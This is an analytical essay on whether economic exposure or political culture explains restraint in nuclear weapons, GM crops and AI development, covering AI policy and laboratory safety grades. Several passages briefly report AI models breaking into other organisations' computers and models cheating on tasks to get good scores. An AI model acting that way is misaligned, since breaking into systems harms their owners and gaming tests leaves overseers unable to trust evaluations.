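A leader's wishes also don't determine what a country builds. Park Chung-hee wanted a South Korean nuclear bomb but gave way to American pressure. Identity may explain why he started the program, but he may have stopped because South Korea was exposed to that pressure.

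Hymans's research also casts doubt on one of Solingen's cases. She lists Argentina among the countries that gave up their nuclear ambitions, and links this to the opening of its economy. In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2021) recalls that he went there expecting to confirm that the military government of 1976 to 1983 had sought a bomb. A senior nuclear official then gave him secret minutes, budgets and plant blueprints that convinced him it never had. In an essay for Smith College, he quotes Conrado Varotto, a physicist who had led Argentina's secret work on enriching uranium, as saying "The bomb is in the human heart or it isn't." Hymans at first doubted him because he seemed to be hiding something. If Argentina had no weapons programme, it is weak evidence that trade stops such programmes.

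Solingen has a good answer to theories based on perception. In her reply to reviewers, she accepts that leaders' perceptions of threats matter but asks what shapes them. For example, she asks whether Japanese leaders see today's China, a trading partner, as they saw Mao's China, which had no trade or diplomatic relations with Japan. If trade makes a rival less frightening, a leader's lack of fear may itself result from economic ties.

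### Public norms and Japan

Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) attributes nuclear restraint to the spread of a belief that responsible states do not build the bomb. Drawing on social psychology, she distinguishes three ways a norm can work. Leaders may be persuaded that restraint is right, copy a country they admire, or conform because they want approval and fear disapproval. Only persuasion clearly differs from deterrence, since a government that conforms to avoid becoming an outcast is also responding to a possible penalty.

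Sweden, one of Rublee's cases, is a fairly good example of persuasion. It was neutral, had no formal American security guarantee and worked towards a nuclear option in the 1950s. Opponents inside the governing Social Democratic party, led by its women's organisation, then made the bomb a moral issue. Public support for the bomb fell sharply, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. American offers of cheap technology for peaceful use gave Sweden another reason to forgo the bomb.

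Japan is the best-known example of a public norm against nuclear weapons. American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and in 1954 fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. More than 30 million people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. A 1955 law restricted nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and in 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country.

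In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Sato privately told the American ambassador that it was common sense to have nuclear weapons if one's rival had them. His restraint therefore did not come from personal conviction. Solingen says Sato knew very well how effective an obstacle domestic politics was.

The norm was still strong four decades later. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, some Japanese politicians wanted to discuss acquiring a bomb. Solingen cites research showing that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, a committed conservative, had to end the discussion because of criticism from his own party, its coalition partner and the opposition, and because of unwelcome attention abroad.

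Solingen counts the Japanese public's aversion to nuclear weapons, often called a "nuclear allergy", among several reasons for Japan's restraint, but she thinks the strategy of economic growth held the others together. This is plausible, but it means we cannot tell from Japan's case what the public norm would have achieved in a poorer or less protected country.

She is more sceptical about the treaty. Japan took seven years to ratify it, and a state that has already decided against the bomb has good reason to sign. Hymans adds that many more countries could build a bomb than had built one even before the treaty system gained much influence in the mid-1970s. A norm within one country may therefore explain restraint better than a norm shared by all countries.

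### National habits of judging technology

Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares the United States, Britain and Germany, which had similar science and wealth but regulated biotechnology differently. Jasanoff traces the difference to their "civic epistemologies", the settled ways in which a society tests claims before acting on them. Americans tend to have rival experts argue, often in court, and trust numbers that look neutral. The British rely more on the judgement of experts with a record of public service, and Germans look for agreement in committees that represent the main interests. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim later described "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that a technology should bring about. In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power, they found that American officials presented the state as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean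 leaders presented nuclear power as a means of national development.

This account is about how countries regulate, and its nuclear evidence concerns power stations rather than weapons. It can still help explain restraint. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters decided by a margin of less than one percentage point not to switch it on. The country wrote off the investment, although no foreign government had threatened it.

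Some Austrians voted against the plant because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied his own future to the result. But opposition to nuclear power became part of how Austrians see their country. A lasting belief can grow out of a narrow and partly accidental decision, so it is risky to use the belief to explain the decision.

### What governments write about AI

Several studies look for national cultures of AI in government documents. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compare the United States, China and the European Union in pairs. They argue that AI policies diverge because of each people's historically rooted stories about who they are and what role government should play in technology, and that economic interests and technical disagreements do not fully explain the differences. But they recommend that governments cooperate on narrow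 technical problems where their practical needs overlap, which suggests that shared interests can sometimes outweigh the stories.

The study covers policy and diplomacy, so it goes a step beyond what governments write, but it doesn't measure whether any of the three has held back from developing a dangerous system.

Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, say they study narratives rather than policies or capabilities. They analysed the setting, characters and plot of the story each power told in 81 official documents from 2016 to mid-2023. American officials described their country as a leader under challenge from China and said the United States had to win the AI race, or at least not lose it. Chinese officials described a historic chance for national "rejuvenation" and aimed to become the leading AI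 power by 2030. European officials were content to be one leader among several and presented trustworthy AI as what set Europe apart.

Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues conclude that governments also want to lead in AI for the status it brings. The American story, which describes a dangerous rival and claims first place for the United States, combines the fear and pride that Hymans associates with a desire for nuclear weapons. If his theory applied to AI, economic penalties would have little effect on leaders who believed this story. But he classifies individual leaders, and a strategy paper that several departments drafted is poor evidence of what a president feels.

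In a larger comparison, *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers found much less sign of national or regional cultures. They scored the latest AI strategies of 56 countries on how much attention each gave to ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate, then grouped countries with similar scores. The four resulting groups do not match the familiar picture in which America stands for innovation, Europe for regulation and China for state direction, and other countries follow one of the three.

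| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with emphasis on climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced, with emphasis on ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, with emphasis on the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Little emphasis on any of the eight themes | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

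France and Germany are in a different group from Italy and Sweden, while China is grouped with India and Japan. A country's group may also depend on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and say the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States in a different group. They warn against treating a strategy as a fixed expression of national identity.

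QUT's *The quest for national AI success across the globe*, an undated repost of a Brookings analysis of 34 strategies, also reports few similarities between culturally similar countries, but a large difference between China and the West. Western governments, led by the United States, were concentrating on AI's dangers, while China put almost all its effort into research and development.

That description of the United States did not last. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* reports that the Trump administration's July 2025 plan promised deregulation and technological supremacy. A national culture should not reverse with an election, so the change fits a theory about leaders much better than one about culture.

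The description of China also shows how misleading strategy documents can be. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* lists Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI from 2022 and 2023, followed by compulsory labels for AI-generated content in 2025. The United States had not passed a comprehensive federal AI law by early 2026. A reader of the strategies alone would have expected the opposite. Davutoğlu notes a different gap, between the cooperative language China uses abroad and the tight control it keeps at home.

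It is also unclear whose beliefs a national narrative expresses. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two American camps, one that wants to slow AI down through collective action and one that wants to beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology leaders, investors and foundations helped persuade the Biden administration that the United States was in a race with China. Companies that gain from fast development have an interest in spreading that story, so economic interests may have partly produced the belief that is supposed to compete with them as an explanation.

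### Why some states centralise AI governance

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, come closer to measuring what states do. They ask why some countries leave AI governance largely to local governments and companies while others concentrate it in the central government. For eight countries, they counted national and local AI rules, scored the role of companies, universities and civil society, and counted open AI models, datasets and developer communities. They compared the results with each country's income, research capacity and ethical risks.

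Their method gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for how far it has a given feature.

| Country | Strong AI research capacity | Decentralised AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The method then tests how reliably one feature goes with another. If x is a country's score for research capacity and y its score for decentralisation, then

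consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

which equals 1 if no country scores higher on research capacity than on decentralisation. Here it is 2.91 / 3.38, or 0.86, which passes Sun and Chen's threshold of 0.8. They conclude that rich countries with strong research tend to decentralise, and that weak research capacity is the main condition for centralising. Ethical risk matters less.

This seems to favour material explanations over cultural ones, although parts of the two measures overlap. Papers, patents and AI systems count towards research capacity, and open models and developer communities count towards decentralisation, so a country with a large AI industry will tend to score highly on both, whatever its government believes. The finding about decentralisation also changes when Sun and Chen apply a stricter threshold, because high ethical risk then has to be present too.

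Sun and Chen describe China as the most decentralised of the eight. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, instead cites China's National Data Administration, created in 2023, as an example of centralisation. Chinese cities and provinces do run their own AI programmes, which gives Sun and Chen's view some support, but counting local rules doesn't show who can overrule them.

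They also use culture to explain individual countries' approaches. They attribute Singapore's unexpectedly centralised approach to its tradition of state planning, and mention American federalism and China's practice of testing policies locally. But none of this explains caution, because both centralised and decentralised governments can allow a reckless training run.

### Beliefs inside the laboratories

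Companies build frontier AI, so the beliefs of their founders and staff may matter more than national culture. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they were worried about safety. By the summer of 2022 they had trained a chatbot, but they held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market. Anthropic had few customers to lose at the time and no regulator was threatening it, so its founders' beliefs explain the delay better than commercial or regulatory pressure does.

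Founding beliefs did not determine how firms later behaved. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the race it had feared was already under way, and in 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. It has since competed hard for customers and capital. Firms appear to depart from their missions when keeping to them would help a rival. The limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon were easier to keep in one respect, because they did not stop it from training more powerful models.

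Employees can make a company act on a belief that its managers would rather set aside, though the effect may not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, when several competitors were already working with the military.

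Staff can also push against restraint. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Some of the directors who removed him were known for their concern about AI risk. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees may have trusted him more than the board, but they also expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his departure put that sale in doubt.

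In July 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* focused on the speed of AI development. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came the next month, so the letter may have influenced them. But the recent break-ins by the companies' own models were reason enough to stop. Any effect the letter had was brief, since both companies released new models in September.

Pressure from employees is hard to classify as either culture or exposure. The employees' motives may be moral, but managers listen because they would struggle to replace anyone who quit. A laboratory whose engineers care about safety has more to lose from a reckless decision, even if its customers and investors do not mind.

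### Inferring culture from behaviour

The main weakness of cultural explanations is that researchers often infer the culture from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose someone says Japan has no bomb because of its nuclear allergy, then cites the lack of a bomb as proof of the allergy. No outcome could count against that claim, because if Japan had built a bomb, the same person could have said the allergy had faded.

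Theories about security have the same problem. Solingen complains that scholars attribute a country's bomb to "acute insecurity" but recognise the insecurity as acute only after the country has tested one. She proposes specifying in advance how much insecurity should lead to a bomb. The equivalent for culture would be to measure beliefs separately from the decision, preferably before it is made.

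Hymans tried to measure leaders' attitudes by counting signs of opposition to a rival and of national pride in their speeches, then placed each leader on a graph. He had learned the value of counting as a student, when he was convinced that French school textbooks were biased against the United States until he counted their positive and negative statements and found that they were not.

Evidence could also disprove his theory, and it did disprove the first version. He had expected fear and hatred of an enemy to be enough to make leaders want the bomb. In Australia he found that every prime minister from Menzies to McMahon had feared Asian communism, but only Gorton had pushed hard for a bomb. On the flight out of the country he added pride as a second requirement. Because he revised the theory to fit Australia, that case is not an independent test of it. India and Argentina are better tests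 because he did his research there afterwards.

The coding may still be biased, because Hymans already knew which countries had built the bomb when he coded the speeches. Leaders also use speeches to prepare the public for policies they have chosen for other reasons, so a proud and fearful speech may be a consequence of the decision to seek the bomb. His original plan, to study the history textbooks that future leaders had read at school, would have reduced this second risk, because nobody could have written those textbooks to justify a later nuclear programme.

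The studies of AI narratives have not solved this problem. Antoine and Chalmers, like Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues, read the documents in which governments announce and defend their AI policies. If such a document matches what the government then does, officials may simply have described their plans accurately, whether those plans came from national identity, fear of a rival or the hope of selling more chips.

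## How can economic exposure and political culture be told apart?

Economic exposure and political culture lead to different predictions about behaviour when one changes and the other stays the same. The table lists these predictions for cases in which someone has credibly threatened to punish risky development, along with two rival explanations that could account for the same behaviour.

| Explanation | Exposure changes, culture does not | Same culture, different exposure | Same exposure, different cultures |
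|---|---|---|---|
| Economic exposure | Caution rises and falls with the possible loss | The more exposed actor is more cautious | Both are equally cautious |
| Political culture | Caution stays the same | Both are equally cautious | Caution differs with beliefs |
| Fear of a competitor | Caution falls if the rival gets closer | The actor with the closest rival is least cautious | The actor with the closest rival is least cautious |
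| Inability to build | The programme slows only if the actor loses chips, money or skills | The less capable actor looks more cautious | The less capable actor looks more cautious |

If a government drops its safety rules just as a rival catches up, observers can easily mistake its fear of the rival for a political culture that tolerates risk. They can also mistake a developer's inability to build for restraint caused by economic exposure, because losing its chip supply both hurts the developer financially and limits what it can build. Researchers therefore also need to find out how close the rival was and what the developer could have built.

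Scholars have offered both economic exposure and political culture as explanations in the case of genetically modified (GM) crops, so the method can be tried on this older technology.

### European caution about GM crops

American regulators treat an approved GM crop as "substantially equivalent" to an ordinary one. The European Union requires labels, records that trace the crop through the food chain, and monitoring after its release. Vigani and Olper (2012), in *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information*, scored 60 countries' GMO rules from 0 to 1, with stricter rules scoring higher. The United States scored 0.35, and EU countries averaged 0.69.

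*Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (Stephan, 2012) finds little evidence that Europe adopted strict rules on genetically modified crops because its producers wanted them. Producers had possible reasons to want them, since European companies were strong in conventional pesticides and a ban would protect European farmers from cheaper imports. But large European companies such as Bayer and Syngenta sold biotechnology around the world and gained nothing from losing their home market. Most farming organisations did not oppose the crops at first, and France's government and mainstream farmers initially saw them as a competitive advantage.

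Stephan thinks public opinion came first and that it expressed moral values and ideas about food. A sizeable majority of Europeans considered GM technology harmful well before the food scandals of the late 1990s, which usually get the blame for their distrust. In America, only 1 or 2 per cent of people named unlabelled GM products as a top concern about food labels.

However, culture does not easily explain why the United States and Europe changed places. *On Butterflies and Frankenstein* (Swinnen and Vandemoortele, 2011) cites research by David Vogel showing that American consumer and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and that many European rules have been stricter since about 1990. The law may also shape the opinions that surveys measure, because people may get used to crops they can buy and distrust crops their government has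 banned.

Swinnen and Vandemoortele offer a model that combines the two explanations. A government decides in each period whether to allow a cheap technology that consumers dislike. It weighs consumers' welfare against producers' profits, and gives producers extra weight because they lobby. The cost of producing one unit is

c = b × s² + a × (s − s₀)²

where s is the standard the producer must meet, s₀ is the standard in the previous period, b sets the cost of meeting the standard and a sets the cost of changing methods.

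Suppose b is 1, a is 2, and the standard is 4 for conventional crops and 3 for GM crops. Conventional farming then costs 16 a unit and GM farming costs 9, and a farmer who changes methods pays another 2 in the first period. American farmers have already changed and European farmers have not. If Europe lifts its ban, its farmers will pay 11 and compete with Americans who pay 9. If Europe keeps the ban, its farmers will pay 16, but Americans who want to sell there will have to change back and pay 18. European farmers therefore have a reason to defend the ban even though it raises their costs.

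In this model, a small or even temporary difference in public attitudes can produce a lasting difference in the law. That fits the order of events in Europe, where most farmers turned against the crops after the public did. But the model is not an empirical test, and Stephan gives a simpler explanation, that the farmers changed their minds because their customers had become hostile.

Statistical comparisons have not settled the matter either. In their 2012 paper, Vigani and Olper list a country's trade position and its consumers' aversion to risk among the important influences on its rules. In the abstract of the published version (2013), they instead mention the country's farm structure and institutions. In both versions, they find that it matters whether a country's mass media are public or private.

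### Fear of losing European buyers

European shoppers' objections to GM food affected farmers in other countries through supermarkets. Gruère and Sengupta (2009), in *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries*, cite a Greenpeace report that 27 of Europe's 30 largest retailers had a policy against GM ingredients. Gruère and Sengupta found 29 cases in 21 countries in which such policies had reportedly influenced government decisions.

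Several of these cases are African. Zambia refused food aid containing GM maize in 2002, partly because traders feared for their exports of green beans, organic baby corn and honey. Namibia banned GM maize from South Africa to protect its beef sales to Europe, because farmers might have fed the maize to their cattle. Egypt rejected a GM potato because it feared losing potato sales in Greece and other EU countries, although it did not export that variety.

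Gruère and Sengupta consider many of the African fears unfounded. Officials assumed that farmers and traders could not keep GM and ordinary crops apart, and that Europe was the only market. A government can therefore hold back because of a loss it has greatly overestimated. Importers seem to have put little direct pressure on officials, who usually heard about the importers' concerns from local traders. In *Will they stay or will they go?*, Gruère and Takeshima (2012) use a model to show that an importer's threat to leave may by itself lower the chance that a GM crop reaches the market.

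Trade may not have been the main reason in every case. Zambia's president also called the food aid poison, so he might have refused it even if his country had exported nothing to Europe. *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* summarises an argument by the political scientist Robert Paarlberg that European influence came through aid, technical advice, campaign groups and cultural ties as well as trade. The paper argues that Europe probably had less influence than this, because most African laws refer to international agreements on biodiversity rather than copying EU rules.

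Comparing crops within one country is more revealing, because the national culture is the same. South Africa grew GM maize but rejected a GM wine yeast after its wine industry feared losing its markets. Farmers in the United States and Canada grew GM maize and soybeans, but producers' groups turned against GM wheat because they expected to lose buyers in Europe and Japan. American culture was permissive about GM food, so it poorly explains the decision on wheat. However, Americans might have objected more to GM wheat because people eat it directly, whereas much of the maize and soy goes to animals.

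This evidence shows that producer interest did not start Europe's caution, and that exposure did hold back particular crops in countries otherwise willing to grow them. How much of Africa's caution came from trade is still uncertain. Culture and exposure can also work together, since Europeans' beliefs about food put other countries' exports at risk.

### American policy from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites as an example of treating safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership". In May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate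 removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

Economic exposure did not shift with this change. The United States depended on the same foreign chip suppliers under both presidents, and no foreign government had threatened to penalise it for unsafe AI. China did not demand safer AI when it imposed magnet controls in the spring of 2025, so the controls gave the United States no reason to keep its safety rules.

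Party politics explains the timing much better. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so as soon as he could. But party doesn't explain everything, because almost every Republican senator voted to remove the ban on state rules.

Rivalry with China probably made deregulation easier to defend. Abiri describes a widespread belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Fear of a competitor should reduce caution when a lead is shrinking like this. However, the Biden administration also saw China as a rival and had restricted its access to chips a year before the 2023 order. Unlike the Trump administration, it did not think that safety rules would make the United States lose the race.

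This is fairly strong evidence against both foreign exposure and national culture as explanations for the change in 2025. It favours party as the main explanation, with rivalry as a contributing cause. Lobbying may also have mattered, since AI companies were making the same argument about rivalry with China. OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

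The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 is harder to explain, because the president and the ruling party had not changed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to set up internal teams to oversee the monitoring. Outside experts would assess these practices, and a committee of each company's board would receive the findings. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that these promises add little to what the companies had already agreed to do.

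The simplest explanation for the accord is that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. Trump had still been calling claims about AI risk a "hoax", so there is little sign that his beliefs had changed. No foreign government had announced a penalty that the accord would avoid. The companies may have signed partly to head off binding rules, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

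The companies also had a legal reason to want the accord. It provides for regular meetings to set safety standards, which may protect them from claims that they are illegally agreeing not to compete. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law to discuss slowing down together. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Here economic exposure discourages caution, because a firm could lose money in court for slowing down alongside its rivals. The accord is only weak evidence for any of the explanations, since it required so little of the companies.

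### Chinese rules and commitments

China should be a good test of what happens when economic exposure falls and political culture stays the same. American chip controls have reduced its exposure since October 2022, but only gradually, because Chinese companies kept renting American chips abroad.

China did not relax its domestic AI rules as its economic exposure fell. The first took effect in March 2022, before the US chip export controls, and China was still adding new ones in 2025. According to China-US Focus, developers need a licence before they release a model, must censor criticism of the Communist Party and are liable for what their models produce. Fear of American penalties cannot explain these rules, because the United States never made its chip sales depend on them.

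The rules therefore seem to have domestic causes, though culture may not be the main one. A ruling party that wants to control public debate has reason to regulate chatbots whatever its citizens believe about technology. Most of the rules also concern content, so they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone trains a dangerous model. A Chinese standards committee did include loss of control in a voluntary safety framework in September 2024 and gave it more attention a year later, but this has no visible link to American policy.

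Chinese developers made safety promises before and after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed safety commitments drafted by a Chinese industry alliance. The American controls had been in place for two years by then, and signing did not get the companies any chips.

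The companies' published plans are less impressive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework. Z.ai was therefore more than a year late in keeping its Seoul promise to publish one.

A firm can evidently neglect its promise without losing access to American chips. The French developer Mistral signed the same commitments as Z.ai and was not put on the US Entity List, yet the index recommends that both firms publish a full framework. Mistral came last, with a score of 0.33, while Z.ai had 0.88. Z.ai's listing in January 2025 may therefore not be why it neglected the promise.

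Overall, the Chinese record weakly favours domestic politics over economic exposure as an explanation. The index's reviewers thought the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Weaker technology or a lack of money could also explain part of the record. A developer behind the frontier has less reason to plan for the most dangerous capabilities, and one short of money may have few people to do the planning.

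### American laboratories compared

The five American laboratories in the index share a national culture, so that culture cannot explain why their grades range from C+ to F. The scores in the table run from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very powerful AI.

| Laboratory | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Main source of income |
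|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Selling AI, mostly to businesses |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Selling AI to consumers and businesses |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Parent company's advertising |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Advertising |
| SpaceXAI (graded as xAI) | F | 0.65 | F | Parent company's rockets and satellite internet |

The grades appear to fit the idea that business customers make a laboratory careful. Anthropic said in 2025 that businesses provided about 80 per cent of its revenue, and OpenAI put its share at about 40 per cent in early 2026. The grades fit less well with the idea that foreign customers have the same effect. Google's parent company and Meta both earn about half their revenue or more outside the United States, but DeepMind scores much higher than Meta. However, most of that foreign revenue comes from advertising, which an AI accident might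 not affect.

Five firms are too few to support a statistical conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two that earn most of their income from selling AI, have the two highest scores. There are ten ways to choose two firms from five, so this would happen by chance one time in ten even if their customers made no difference to the scores. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty, and no set of scores could have met that standard in this comparison.

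The founders' beliefs fit the grades about as well as exposure to customers does. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind worried openly about advanced AI, and their laboratories have the three highest scores. Elon Musk has also warned about AI for many years, but the reviewers found no evidence that his company had a meaningful safety team. The most useful comparison is between DeepMind and Meta, because advertising revenue protects both from the reactions of AI customers. DeepMind's higher score slightly favors beliefs inside the laboratory over customer pressure as the explanation.

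The index is also an imperfect measure of restraint, because a firm can earn credit for publishing information and written policies without delaying anything. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. SpaceXAI was the only American laboratory that did not answer.

Tests of the models themselves produce a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated to get a good score on a task in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in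 the material they read. Business customers want models that don't cheat and that resist such instructions, so a firm may work on both to win sales and still be unwilling to delay a dangerous model.

There is better evidence that exposure to regulators restrains firms than that exposure to customers does. The Future of Life Institute notes that all five American laboratories published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that they were preparing to comply, although the reviewers thought the frameworks had "weak teeth".

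More importantly, the four highest-graded laboratories, including Anthropic, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have replaced it. The four have different customers and founding beliefs but compete with one another, so fear of competitors best explains their shared retreat. The growing capability of their models could also have contributed, because a pledge to pause is harder to stand by once a firm may soon have to act on it.

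Following each laboratory over time would be a better test than comparing five at once. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 increased its exposure to outside investors but left its founders in control. If the company's safety practices change over the next few years while its leaders' beliefs and its lead over competitors stay the same, exposure will be a more likely explanation.
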